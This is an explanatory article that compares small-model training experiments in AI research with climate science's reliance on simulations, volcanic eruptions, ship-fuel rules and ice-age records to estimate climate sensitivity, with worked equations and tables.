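# Small-model experiments in AI and single-planet evidence in climate science: which field can forecast better?

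## What does each field predict, and what can it experiment on?

Climate scientists and AI developers both forecast systems that they cannot try out in advance. Climate scientists want to know how far the Earth will warm as carbon dioxide builds up, and AI developers want to know how well a very large language model will perform before they pay hundreds of millions of dollars to build it. The two fields differ in what they can experiment on. Nobody can raise carbon dioxide on one Earth, hold it steady on an identical second one and compare the results. Michalak and Platt (2026), in *The Algorithmic Planet*, an essay on AI and climate research, give this as one reason why scientists still debate something as basic as how much a doubling of carbon dioxide warms the planet. Their other reason is that observations of the Earth are too sparse to show how its clouds, oceans and land cover have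 changed together.

A laboratory can make that kind of comparison with small language models as often as its budget allows. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) assembled fifty training runs, ten at each of five sizes, to see how much chance affects training. The ten models of each size share the same code, text collection and settings. They differ only in the random seed, a number that fixes a model's starting values and the way the training text is shuffled into batches. If one of the ten turns out worse than the others, the researchers know to look for the cause in those starting values or that shuffling.

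This contrast raises the questions of whether being able to experiment leads to better forecasts, and where results from small models have failed to carry over to large ones.

### Training a language model

A language model is a program that takes a passage of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, adjustable numbers also called weights. A commercial model has billions of them. They start at random values, so the model's first predictions are useless. Developers then run the model on an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce its mistakes. This stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 experts.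 In post-training, developers refine the model with selected examples, human ratings and problems whose answers a computer can check.

The quantity that pre-training drives down is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. For a single token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

loss = −ln *p*

A model's loss on a token is 0.69 if it gave the right token a probability of 0.5, and 2.30 if it gave it only 0.1. Developers average this over a large sample of text, usually text they kept out of training, and lower is better. The average never reaches zero because no person or model could guess every next word. Customers pay for working code or solved equations rather than a low loss, and researchers call tests of such abilities downstream tasks.

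Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into a training run, counted in FLOPs (floating-point operations). Researchers usually estimate it from the number of parameters *N* and the number of training tokens *D*:

*C* ≈ 6*ND*

The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to make each prediction and four more to work out the correction. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies the formula to a range of openly available models. By this estimate, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens took 4.8 × 10²² FLOPs, while Qwen3-8B, which is the same size but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, took 1.7 × 10²⁴. Parameter count is therefore a poor guide to the size of a training run, especially for models that use only some of their parameters on each token. Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion per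 token, and its training took less compute than Qwen3-8B's.

The other choices behind a run make up its recipe: the architecture, the mixture of data, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters, and the rules for changing settings as models grow. Hyperparameters are settings that developers pick before training starts, such as the size of each adjustment.

### Modelling the climate

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines climate in its glossary as a statistical description of weather, classically over 30 years. A climate forecast therefore covers averages and frequencies, not the weather on a given day decades ahead. The atmosphere is chaotic, so a tiny change in its present state leads to large and seemingly unpredictable changes later. The IPCC notes that the statistics of a chaotic system may still be predictable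 even when its exact state is not.

Language models show a similar pattern. Van der Wal and colleagues compared models of the same size on multiple-choice questions and found that overall accuracy was generally consistent from seed to seed, but individual answers were not. Two models that differed only in their seed ended training with an agreement score of about 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In both fields, then, aggregates look easier to forecast than individual cases.

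A climate model is a computer simulation of the atmosphere, oceans, ice and land. It divides the planet into cells and uses physical equations to calculate how air, heat and moisture move between them. Some processes, especially those in clouds, are too small for the cells to capture, so scientists approximate them and adjust the approximations until the simulation matches past observations. The adjustable terms are called parameters, as in a language model, but a climate model has far fewer of them.

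Scientists describe what pushes the climate in terms of forcing, a change in the Earth's energy balance imposed from outside, in watts per square metre. A brighter sun, a volcanic eruption and added carbon dioxide are all forcings. The planet responds by warming or cooling until the energy it radiates to space again balances what it absorbs. Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide, and in the simplest treatment it is a ratio:

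warming = *F* / λ

Here *F* is the forcing from the doubling, about 4 watts per square metre, and λ is the extra energy the planet sheds for each degree of warming. The planet would settle about 3°C warmer if λ were 1.3 watts per square metre per degree, and 4°C warmer if λ were 1.0.

The difficult term to estimate is λ, because it depends on feedbacks. For instance, warmer air holds more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas, so the initial warming causes further warming. Clouds both reflect sunlight and trap heat, and it is harder to work out how warming changes their net effect.

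### What an experiment needs

In a controlled experiment, the experimenter chooses an intervention instead of waiting for one to happen, and compares the result with a case that is identical except for the intervention. The experimenter also repeats the experiment to measure how much the outcome varies without any deliberate change.

| System | Chosen intervention | Comparison case | Repetition | Distance from the system of interest |
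|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Earth | No | No | No | None |
| A simulated Earth | Yes | Yes | Yes | Full-sized, but partly approximate |
| A full-scale language model | Yes | Rarely | Rarely | None |
| Small language models | Yes | Yes | Yes | Same kind of system, much less compute |

Humanity is intervening in the Earth's climate, but nobody designed the intervention as an experiment, and several things are changing at once. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster et al., 2026) estimates that human-caused warming reached 1.37°C above the 1850–1900 level in 2025 and was rising by 0.27°C per decade. It attributes that rate to record greenhouse gas emissions and a weakening of the cooling from aerosols, the fine airborne particles that reflect sunlight. Scientists have no second Earth with the same greenhouse gas emissions and unchanged aerosols to compare with ours, so they have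 to calculate how much each cause contributes.

The same gap exists for a single flight. Michalak and Platt describe efforts to steer aircraft away from air in which their condensation trails would persist and warm the planet. Satellites can detect whether a trail formed, but it is far harder to establish how much the trail warmed the Earth, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the flight.

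AI developers have more control over a full-scale model than climate scientists have over the Earth, since they choose everything that goes into it. But they mostly can't compare it with the models they decided not to train. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers had been judging their methods for choosing training data without this comparison. They would pick a dataset based on small experiments, train one large model on it and find that the model was good, but they never learned how the rejected dataset would have done at that size. Repeated runs of large models are also scarce. Among the earlier sets of repeated runs that van der Wal and colleagues review, the one with the largest models consists of ten runs of a model with 7 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens. By the 6*ND* formula, each run took about 9 × 10²¹ FLOPs, roughly one two-hundredth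 of the compute used to train Qwen3-8B. A leading model therefore resembles the Earth in that researchers have only one outcome to study.

All three ingredients are available at small scale. Magnusson and colleagues trained 1,050 models, covering 25 data recipes, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds. Some of the recipes were the same collection of text with one part removed, such as computer code or Reddit posts, so a difference in results could be attributed to the missing part. For some recipes, runs at the largest size that differed only in their seed had a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points on most tasks, so a one-point lead for one dataset in a single pair of runs could easily be luck.

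Two of the fifty PolyPythias runs, both at the largest size of 410 million parameters, produced models that scored more than two standard deviations from the average for their size on tests of ability. In both runs, the loss had jumped suddenly during training. A researcher who had trained only one of these models could not have known that it was unusual.

AI companies spend a good deal of money on small experiments. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), an analysis for Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that roughly a tenth of this went to the final training runs of its released models. The shares at MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies, were about 23% and 12%. The rest paid for synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models as well as small experiments.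 Even so, a company that spends this way has ample compute to test ideas before it commits to a large run.

Small models are real trained systems, not simulations, but some of their properties change with size. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) tried random combinations of hyperparameters at several model sizes and counted how many came close to the best achievable loss. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% did, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A promising idea can therefore look bad in a small model because nobody tuned the model carefully enough, when the same careless tuning would do less harm in a larger one.

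Other differences between small and large models come from the data, so researchers have to work out which training conditions to scale down along with the model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes testing each change to the recipe for a language model named Beam on a model ladder, a family of models of increasing size, from about 300 million to 6 billion parameters. The target model had 23 billion active parameters and was going to train on some of its text more than once. The small models needed fewer tokens, so with the full collection available they would have trained on fresh text throughout. The developers had to restrict the data for the smaller models so that they, too, repeated some of it.

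Climate modellers can experiment on simulated Earths. They can double carbon dioxide in one run, leave it alone in another, and repeat both from slightly different starting weather. The simulated planet is full-sized, so they don't have to extrapolate from small to large. But it is not the real Earth, and the difference matters most for clouds. More than half of the variation between models' predictions comes from their treatment of clouds, according to Quanta Magazine's *Climate Physicists Face the Ghosts in Their Machines* (2026). Rerunning one model does not expose an error in how it treats clouds, because every run shares that error. Modellers have to look for it by comparing models with one another and with observations, including traces of past climates in ice and sediment.

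### Forecasts with and without an "if"

A conditional forecast gives the outcome for stated inputs, whereas an unconditional forecast requires the forecaster to predict the inputs too.

Most long-range statements about the climate are conditional. JRC's *Climate projection*, a glossary entry from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that follows the IPCC, reserves the word "projection" for the simulated response to a given scenario of future emissions or concentrations. If emissions take a different path, the projection has not failed, because its condition was not met. Earth System Science Data's *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (2026), the journal's announcement of the paper by Forster and colleagues, states without a condition that human-caused warming will pass 1.5°C in about four years. That date still holds only if the recent rate of warming continues, which depends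 partly on future emissions. From 1.37°C, at 0.27°C per decade, the remaining 0.13°C takes just under five years counted from 2025. At the ends of the range that Forster and colleagues give for the rate, 0.2 to 0.4°C per decade, it takes between three and six and a half years.

OpenAI's forecast of the final loss of GPT-4, its 2023 model, was conditional because it took the training compute and recipe as given. An unconditional forecast of what AI systems will be able to do by 2030 is much harder, because it depends on how much companies invest and which techniques they invent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives no single answer, and instead presents four scenarios from the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, that range from stagnation to accelerating progress. It also notes that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from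 extra computation while a model is in use, and less from larger models alone. Even a perfect forecast of pre-training loss would have missed much of that improvement.

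## What stands in for a controlled experiment on the Earth?

Climate scientists have no second Earth to use as a control, so they rely on two substitutes. They run experiments on simulated planets, where they can change one factor and hold the rest fixed. They also study natural experiments, such as volcanic eruptions, that disturb the real climate strongly enough for its response to stand out. Researchers often combine the two because a simulation can misrepresent the Earth, and they can't observe the same period without the eruption.

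### Experiments on a simulated planet

To estimate how much of the recent warming people have caused, modellers simulate history twice. They first run the model for several centuries with the atmosphere of about 1850, so that its oceans settle. They then simulate the years up to the present with all the known forcings, including greenhouse gases, aerosols, volcanic eruptions and changes in the sun. Next, they repeat the simulation from 1850 with only the eruptions and solar changes. Apart from chance variations in the weather, the temperature difference between the two simulations is the warming that people caused in that model. Modellers can also add greenhouse gases or aerosols alone to estimate the contribution of each.

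In its 2021 assessment, the IPCC combined simulations with observations to estimate that people had warmed the planet by 1.07°C between 1850–1900 and 2010–2019. It put the contribution of the sun and volcanoes at between −0.1 and 0.1°C.

Another standard experiment is deliberately unrealistic. Modellers let a simulated climate settle, then abruptly quadruple its carbon dioxide and hold it there. This isolates the response to carbon dioxide and makes it large enough to stand out from chance variations. It also separates fast effects from slow ones. *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* (Clark, Arcomano and colleagues, 2026) reports this experiment with a physical model called SHiELD. The model's stratosphere, the layer of air above most of the weather, cooled by about 7.5°C in 60 days. The surface takes far longer to respond because the oceans absorb heat slowly.

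The same experiment yields an estimate of λ, the extra energy the planet sheds for each degree of warming. Just after the jump, the planet takes in more energy than it sheds, and this imbalance *N* shrinks as the surface warms:

*N* = *F* − λ*T*

Here *F* is the forcing and *T* is the warming so far. *A new method for diagnosing radiative forcing and climate sensitivity* (Gregory, Ingram and colleagues, 2004) plotted *N* against *T* and fitted a straight line. The line starts at *F*, falls with a slope of λ and reaches zero at the eventual warming. Suppose the imbalance starts at 8 watts per square metre and has fallen to 4 by the time the surface has warmed by 3°C. Then λ is 4 ÷ 3, or about 1.3, and the imbalance will reach zero at 6°C. Forcing rises roughly with the logarithm of the concentration, so a quadrupling produces about twice the forcing of a doubling, and this model's climate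 sensitivity is about half of 6°C, or 3°C.

Without this shortcut, modellers would have to simulate thousands of years for the deep ocean to settle, whereas the usual run covers about 150. The shortcut assumes that λ stays constant, but in many models λ falls as warming proceeds, so the straight line gives too low an estimate.

Modellers can also remove the ocean's response by setting the sea surface temperature themselves. They raise it everywhere by 4°C and leave carbon dioxide unchanged, so any change in the clouds is a response to the warming and not to the gas. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, note that observations of the real Earth mix the two effects, because temperature and greenhouse gases have risen together.

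All of these comparisons must be repeated, because any two runs also differ in their weather. In *ACE2-SOM*, Clark, Watt-Meyer and colleagues (2024) started five runs from different days near the end of one simulation, let them drift apart for a year, and used the next ten years. Averaging *n* such runs shrinks the chance part of the result by a factor of √*n*. If the weather typically shifts a run's global temperature by 0.1°C in a given year, the average of 25 runs is off by about 0.02°C. Averaging leaves the forced change, which the model produces whatever its starting weather. To study the first weeks after a quadrupling of CO₂, Clark's group later used 36 runs, started a month apart over three years, so that the average covered every season. The random seeds in van der Wal and colleagues' language models serve the same purpose.

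The real Earth is like one of these runs, not their average. Even if a model were perfect, the average of its runs would be smoother than the thermometer record, so modellers check whether the record falls within the spread of the runs.

To test a model's approximations, modellers vary its uncertain parameters, such as the rate at which clouds mix with the dry air around them, instead of its starting weather. Running many versions with different values shows how far a forecast depends on them. *Uncertainty in predictions of the climate response to rising levels of greenhouse gases* (Stainforth, Aina and colleagues, 2005) describes more than 2,000 such simulations, run on volunteers' home computers. Versions that matched the present climate about as well as other models of the time had climate sensitivities from less than 2°C to more than 11°C. A good match with today's climate therefore left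 climate sensitivity, the main quantity of interest, highly uncertain.

Newer methods are meant to narrow the range by weighting the versions. Beucler and colleagues describe how this is done by the Climate Modeling Alliance, a group that builds models from physics and machine learning. The group runs the model with various parameter values and measures how badly each run fits the observations. It then trains a fast statistical stand-in for the model to predict the misfit for untried values, and uses those predictions to draw a large sample of plausible settings. Running the climate model with those settings gives a range of forecasts. But every version in the sample uses the same equations, so if the equations leave something out, varying the parameters won't reveal it.

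### Clouds, and errors that every model shares

The largest doubts about those equations concern clouds. In 2022 the US Department of Energy ran a global model with cells about three kilometres across on Frontier, then the world's most powerful supercomputer, but low clouds can be only metres across. Tapio Schneider, who leads the Climate Modeling Alliance, told Quanta Magazine that simulating them directly would take about 100 billion times the computing power available. Modellers instead add terms to the equations that estimate the combined effect of all the clouds in a cell from its average conditions.

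Small errors in these terms have large effects. George Matheou, a cloud physicist at the University of Connecticut, told the magazine that an error of 2 or 3% in cloud cover changes the predicted warming by several degrees. Modellers set the terms from patchy observations, and he admits that "you have to guess a little bit." Physicists can replace some of the guesswork with detailed simulations of small areas of sky. A team at Google produced more than 8,000 of these simulations, covering 500 places in the Pacific in all four seasons, and Schneider's group used them to set its cloud parameters.

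As computing power has grown, climate models have improved less at simulating rain than at simulating most other things. Colfescu, Bracco and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Aware Earth System Science*, scored 159 models from five generations of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, in which research groups around the world run the same experiments. The typical model's error in reproducing the observed climate fell by about 13.5% for each doubling of estimated compute. At this rate, halving the latest generation's overall error would take about 28 times its compute. Between the first generation and the latest, error in surface air temperature fell by a factor of 2.7, but error in rainfall fell by only 7%. The researchers can't say how much of the improvement came from compute rather than better science, because both advanced together.

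An error that every model shares escapes all of the designs above. The warming in run *j* of model *i* can be written as a sum:

simulated warming = true warming + *b* + *dᵢ* + *eᵢⱼ*

The term *b* is the error all the models share, *dᵢ* is the error specific to one model, and *eᵢⱼ* is chance variation. Averaging runs that start from different conditions shrinks *eᵢⱼ*. Changing parameters and comparing models give some idea of the size of *dᵢ*. Comparing runs can't reveal *b*, because it is the same in all of them.

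Subtracting one run from another removes some errors. A model that is two degrees too cold both with and without extra carbon dioxide still gives the right warming. In the 2024 experiments by Clark and colleagues, a coarse version of the physical model had large errors in each climate, but these mostly cancelled when the researchers subtracted the present climate from one with tripled carbon dioxide. Subtraction doesn't help if the model responds too strongly or too weakly to the forcing, the error that matters most for a forecast.

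The models in the same experiments also shared a deliberate error. For simplicity, the researchers gave them all sea ice that follows the same seasonal cycle every year and does not shrink as the planet warms. Real ice melts and exposes dark water, which absorbs more sunlight and adds to the warming. All the models therefore showed little or no warming over icy seas. The researchers cite earlier work in which leaving out this feedback reduced high-latitude warming by a factor of between 1.4 and 2.2. They knew about the error because they had introduced it, but the models would have agreed just as closely if it had been an oversight.

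### Mount Pinatubo

Scientists need observations of the real Earth to find a shared error, ideally from after a sudden, well-measured disturbance. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines on 15 June 1991 was one such disturbance. It sent an estimated 20 million tons of sulphur dioxide and ash more than 20 kilometres high, according to *Volcanoes and Climate Change* (Wolfe, 2000). The gas turned into droplets of sulphuric acid, which cooled the surface by reflecting sunlight and warmed the stratosphere by absorbing infrared radiation.

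James Hansen of NASA called the eruption "an acid test" of his ability to simulate climate, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Acid Test' of Volcano-Climate Tie*. From measurements presented that September, his group estimated that the forcing would be about 1.7 times that of El Chichón, a Mexican volcano that erupted in 1982. The group put this estimate into the same model it had used in 1988 to forecast greenhouse warming. Hansen, Lacis and colleagues (1992), in *Potential climate impact of Mount Pinatubo eruption*, predicted that strong cooling would begin late in 1991 and peak late in 1992. They expected it to outweigh the warming from a developing El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, and to give way to record warmth later in the decade. The predicted cooling was about half a degree, according to a later *Science* news item, *Pinatubo global cooling on target*.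 The paper discusses the "coming Soviet winter" and the next spring's cherry blossom, so the group clearly wrote it before most of the cooling had happened. That makes it a registered prediction, one that forecasters put on record before anyone could know the result.

The planet cooled by about as much as the group had predicted. Parker, Wilson and colleagues found in *The impact of Mount Pinatubo on world-wide temperatures* that the eruption lowered temperatures by up to 0.5°C at the surface and up to 0.6°C in the troposphere, the lower atmosphere, for some months in mid-1992. The cooling peaked somewhat earlier than predicted. Record warmth returned later in the decade, as expected.

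Some details of the forecast were wrong. Hansen, Sato and colleagues (1996), in *A Pinatubo Climate Modeling Investigation*, found that the model had cooled the surface and troposphere somewhat too much. Its stratosphere warmed by a few degrees, as the real one did, but the warming ended too soon. The model also did not fully reproduce the warming that changes in the winds brought to the northern continents in the two winters after the eruption. It had only nine atmospheric layers, with one or two in the stratosphere, so it was poorly suited to simulating those wind changes.

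The result is less informative about long-term warming than it may seem, because the forcing faded before the oceans had time to adjust. A simple calculation shows why. Treat the climate as a layer of water that stores heat:

*C* × (rate of change of *T*) = *F* − λ*T*

A layer 50 metres deep has a heat capacity *C* of about 2 × 10⁸ joules per square metre per degree. If a volcano imposes a forcing of −3 watts per square metre for one year, the layer cools by 0.43°C when λ is 1.3 and by 0.44°C when λ is 1.0. No thermometer network could detect that 0.01°C difference amid the usual variations in the weather. Yet the same two values of λ lead to 3°C and 4°C, respectively, of eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide. Hansen, Sato and colleagues likewise say that the short-term response to an eruption depends only weakly on climate sensitivity.

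The models matched earlier eruptions less well. The same researchers averaged the five largest eruptions since about 1880, including Pinatubo, and found a peak cooling of 0.25 ± 0.1°C, while models typically gave about 0.5°C for eruptions of that size. They thought the likelier explanations were errors in the models' ocean response or in the estimates of the forcing, which was known much less accurately for the older eruptions. Pinatubo was the first large eruption with good measurements of both the forcing and the response.

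*Global Cooling After the Eruption of Mount Pinatubo* (Soden, Wetherald and colleagues, 2002) used those measurements to test a single feedback. The water-vapour feedback should also work in reverse, so air that cools after an eruption should dry, causing further cooling. Satellites showed that atmospheric water vapour fell by roughly 3% as the lower atmosphere cooled by about half a degree. This is close to what physics suggests, since air can hold about 7% more vapour for each degree of warming. The paper's climate model produced a similar drying. With the water-vapour feedback switched off, the model cooled too little to match the observations.

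This is stronger evidence than the match in temperature alone. The eruption was a real intervention, and the simulation showed what would happen on a planet without the water vapour feedback, a comparison the Earth could not provide. The result supports the models' treatment of water vapour, which is one of the main reasons they predict more warming than carbon dioxide would cause directly. It doesn't settle how clouds will respond to lasting warmth.

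### Cleaner ship fuel

A change in shipping rules created a natural experiment that bears more directly on clouds. In January 2020 the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, cut the maximum sulphur content of most ships' fuel from 3.5% to 0.5%. Sulphur pollution supplies particles on which water vapour condenses. With fewer particles, a cloud has fewer and larger droplets and reflects less sunlight. The atmospheric scientist Chris Bretherton saw an extreme case on a research flight off Chile in 2008. A thin cloud showed rainbow colours, and he concluded the air was so clean that the vapour had condensed into unusually large droplets, Quanta Magazine reports.

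The effect on global temperature is much harder to isolate than Pinatubo's. The forcing is several times smaller, and it doesn't fade after a year or two, so researchers can't watch the climate recover. Other events around the same time also make the effect harder to measure. The pandemic reduced traffic and industrial pollution in 2020, the Hunga Tonga volcano put a large amount of water vapour into the stratosphere in 2022, and a strong El Niño began in 2023. China was cutting its own sulphur pollution over the same period.

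Estimates of the forcing differ widely as a result. Yuan, Song and colleagues put it at about 0.2 watts per square metre averaged over the oceans, or roughly 0.14 over the whole planet, in *Abrupt reduction in shipping emission as an inadvertent geoengineering termination shock produces substantial radiative warming* (2024). Hansen and co-authors put the global figure at about 0.5 in *Global Warming Has Accelerated* (2025). Researchers can show that the clouds have changed by comparing shipping lanes with the waters on either side, but they need a model to turn that change into a global temperature, and the answer depends on how the model treats clouds.

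### Does agreement with observations confirm a model?

Philosophers and earth scientists have argued for decades over what a successful prediction, such as the cooling after Pinatubo, shows about a model. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, argued that nobody can verify a model of a natural system, in the sense of showing that it is true. One reason is that a wrong model can make a correct prediction. A model that overestimated the forcing from Pinatubo and underestimated the climate's response could still have predicted the right amount of cooling. The other reason is that natural systems are open, meaning that something outside the model can always affect the result and scientists never have all the measurements the model needs as inputs. They accepted that agreement with observations supports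 a model, but only ever partially. They thought models were most useful for exploring questions and challenging existing ideas.

In *Confirmation and Adequacy-for-Purpose in Climate Modelling* (2009), the philosopher Wendy Parker replied that we should ask whether a climate model is adequate for a particular purpose, such as predicting the average global temperature to within half a degree, rather than whether the whole model is true, since every model contains simplifications that its builders know to be false. An observation supports the claim that a model is adequate if an adequate model would probably match the observation and an inadequate one probably would not. By this standard, matching the observations made after Pinatubo erupted is good evidence that a model can predict the short-term effect of reflected sunlight, but poor evidence that it can predict rainfall in India in 2080.

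Elisabeth Lloyd, another philosopher of science, gives the models more credit. In *Confirmation and Robustness of Climate Models* (2010), she argued that a match with one temperature record is only part of the evidence. Models also match many other observations, and parts of them have independent support, such as laboratory measurements of how carbon dioxide absorbs infrared radiation. She also counts agreement among models as evidence. If many models include the greenhouse effect but differ in their other assumptions, and all reproduce the observed warming, then their result probably doesn't depend on any one group's simplifications.

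They disagree about how independent the models are. Parker argued in *When Climate Models Agree* (2011) that agreement among models does not by itself justify more confidence in a prediction, since modelling groups use similar methods and may share errors. Lloyd's argument is strong for the claim that greenhouse gases warm the planet, because laboratory evidence independently supports the element the models have in common. It is weaker for the exact amount of warming, which depends on clouds. All the models approximate clouds, and no comparable measurements exist for them. Beucler and colleagues also say that scientists cannot verify physical models against climates that nobody has observed.

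It also matters when the modellers saw the data. If they adjusted a model until it reproduced twentieth-century temperatures, the match shows little more than that the adjustment worked. Hansen's group forecast temperatures that nobody had yet recorded, so it could not have adjusted its model to fit them.

### A fitted model outside its training conditions

Physical models use equations that should still hold in a climate nobody has seen. Climate emulators have much less physics built in. They are neural networks trained to reproduce a physical model's output with far less computation. ACE2-SOM, which the Allen Institute for AI built with the US government's Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory, simulates about 1,500 years a day, compared with 11 for the SHiELD model it imitates. It combines a learned model of the atmosphere with a slab ocean, a single layer of water whose temperature is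 calculated from the heat flowing in and out.

Clark and colleagues trained ACE2-SOM on simulations of three settled climates, with carbon dioxide at one, two and four times its 1997 level. They then tested it at three times that level, which was absent from its training. Its errors were smaller than those of a coarser physical model, by 74% for the pattern of surface temperature and 70% for rainfall. When carbon dioxide rose by 2% a year, ACE2-SOM also tracked the surface warming accurately, but its stratosphere went through two abrupt shifts that did not occur in the physical model.

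ACE2-SOM clearly failed when carbon dioxide was abruptly quadrupled. In the physical model, the lower atmosphere warms gradually along with the ocean, but in ACE2-SOM it jumped almost at once towards the climate that normally goes with that much carbon dioxide, and completed the change in roughly 90 days. The stratosphere took less than 15 days to adjust, compared with about 60 in the physical model. The air gained heat and moisture without a matching flow of energy from the sea or from space, which is physically impossible.

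A third of the emulator's training data came from a climate with quadrupled carbon dioxide, so only the combination of high carbon dioxide with a cool ocean was new. In training, more carbon dioxide had always come with a warmer sea, so the network could not learn their separate effects. The researchers confirmed this by changing the carbon dioxide while holding the atmosphere fixed. The infrared radiation leaving the surface depends on the surface's temperature, so it should have stayed the same, but the emulator's prediction for it changed. Another of the emulator's predictions correctly stayed the same, but only by luck, since copies trained from other random seeds got it wrong.

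The slab ocean nonetheless warmed at about the right speed because several large errors in the heat flows at its surface happened to cancel. Anyone who checked only the ocean's temperature would have concluded that the emulator was working. Oreskes and her co-authors warned about this kind of false reassurance.

Training on history causes the same confusion. Clark and colleagues examined a related emulator, ACE2-SHiELD, which was trained on simulations of 1940 to 2020. They gave it the sea temperatures observed since 1979 but held carbon dioxide at its 1979 level. In the emulator, the air near the surface warmed by only about 0.3°C between 1980 and 2020, much less than in the physical model under the same conditions. In earlier tests, the emulator predicted that the land would cool when researchers made the sea 4°C warmer and left carbon dioxide unchanged.

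In 2026, Clark's group designed an experiment to break the link between sea surface temperature and carbon dioxide. They ran nine five-year simulations with the physical model. In each, they warmed the sea surface by 1°C a year and reset carbon dioxide every 30 days to a random level between a quarter of a central value and four times it. They then trained a new emulator on these simulations and some of the older data, a total of 90 simulated years, compared with 120 for ACE2-SOM. The new emulator reproduced the response to an abrupt quadrupling of carbon dioxide well. With a sea 4°C warmer, its typical error in the temperature response was only 0.22°C.

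The researchers had also changed the network's design and forced it to conserve energy, so they trained versions without the new simulations to see which change had mattered. Those versions adjusted more slowly than ACE2-SOM but still too fast, so the repair required more varied data. That data could only have come from a simulation, because carbon dioxide on the real Earth has never jumped up and down every month.

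The new emulator still inherits any errors in the physical model. It can also behave strangely in ways its makers don't yet understand. In one of four 1,000-year test runs, the stratosphere suddenly lost almost all its water in year 506, and the air near the surface then warmed by 1.6°C in about eight years.

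## What do past climates add?

Ice ages lasted for thousands of years, long enough for the oceans to adjust, whereas Mount Pinatubo's haze cleared too soon. Researchers can therefore use ice ages to estimate how the real Earth, including its clouds, eventually responds to a forcing.

Researchers work out from physical traces how much warmer or colder the planet was. They then estimate the forcing, divide the temperature change by it, and correct for the ways that climate differed from a modern one with doubled carbon dioxide. The most studied case is the Last Glacial Maximum, the coldest part of the last ice age, about 21,000 years ago. Ice sheets covered much of North America and northern Europe, and the air held about 190 parts per million of carbon dioxide, compared with 285 before industrialisation.

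### Reading temperature from the seabed

Researchers infer ancient temperatures from proxies, measurable traces that vary with temperature. Foraminifera, single-celled sea creatures, build shells that contain more magnesium in warmer water. The mix of oxygen isotopes in the shells also depends on temperature. Some algae make fatty molecules called alkenones, whose structure varies with water temperature. The shells and alkenones sink to the seafloor, where later layers of mud bury them.

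Tierney, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Glacial cooling and climate sensitivity revisited*, gathered 956 such measurements from between 23,000 and 19,000 years ago. They compared them with 879 from the past 4,000 years. A simple average would have been misleading because the sites cluster near coasts, where sediment builds up quickly. The researchers therefore combined the measurements with simulations, a technique called data assimilation:

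new estimate = simulated value + *K* × (measured value − simulated value)

The weight *K* depends on how uncertain the simulation and the measurement are. If a model simulates 3°C of cooling at a site, a shell indicates 5°C, and the two are equally uncertain, then *K* is one half and the new estimate is 4°C. The method also corrects the estimates for places without measurements if their simulated temperatures rise and fall with the site's. In practice, the researchers converted the simulated climate into shell chemistry and compared that with the measured chemistry, which let them account for other influences on the shells, such as salinity.

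"Glacial cooling and climate sensitivity revisited" estimates that the planet's surface was 6.1°C colder at the Last Glacial Maximum than before industrialisation, with a 95% range of 5.7 to 6.5°C. Previous estimates ranged from 1.7 to 8.0°C. The paper checks its reconstruction against oxygen isotopes in ice cores and cave deposits, which were not used to make it. The reconstruction explained 67% of the variation in those records, while the climate simulations used to build it explained 35% on their own.

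However, all the simulations came from one family of models, so the researchers warn that their range could be too narrow. The proxies without data assimilation gave 5.6°C. Air bubbles in polar ice also provide evidence of a colder ocean. Cold water dissolves more of the inert gases, which leaves less of them in the air that the bubbles preserve. Seltzer, Davidson and colleagues (2024), in *Global ocean cooling of 2.3°C during the last glacial maximum*, used these gases to estimate that the ocean as a whole was 2.27 ± 0.46°C colder. This figure includes deep water, so it is not a direct check on the surface estimate.

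### From cooling to climate sensitivity

The next step is to estimate the forcing. Air bubbles in ice cores record the greenhouse gases directly, and Tierney and colleagues calculated that their lower levels had a forcing of −2.48 watts per square metre. The ice sheets reflected sunlight, as did land that the falling sea had exposed, for a further −3.64 watts on average across models. The air was also dustier. Altogether, the forcing came to about −6.8 watts, and a doubling of carbon dioxide produces 3.80, so:

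climate sensitivity = (6.1 ÷ 6.8) × 3.80 = 3.4°C

The published 95% range is 2.4 to 4.5°C. Repeating the calculation with one input at a time moved to the end of its range shows where most of that uncertainty comes from:

| Cooling (°C) | Forcing (watts per square metre) | Climate sensitivity (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 6.1 | −6.8 | 3.4 |
| 5.7 | −6.8 | 3.2 |
| 6.5 | −6.8 | 3.6 |
| 6.1 | −5.2 | 4.5 |
| 6.1 | −9.6 | 2.4 |

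Uncertainty in the forcing alone produces a range nearly as wide as the published one, so even a perfect temperature reconstruction would leave most of the uncertainty in place. The ice sheets are the largest source, with estimates from −2.6 to −5.2 watts per square metre, and estimates for dust run from 0 to −2. Both sets of figures come from climate models, so the result is not purely an observation.

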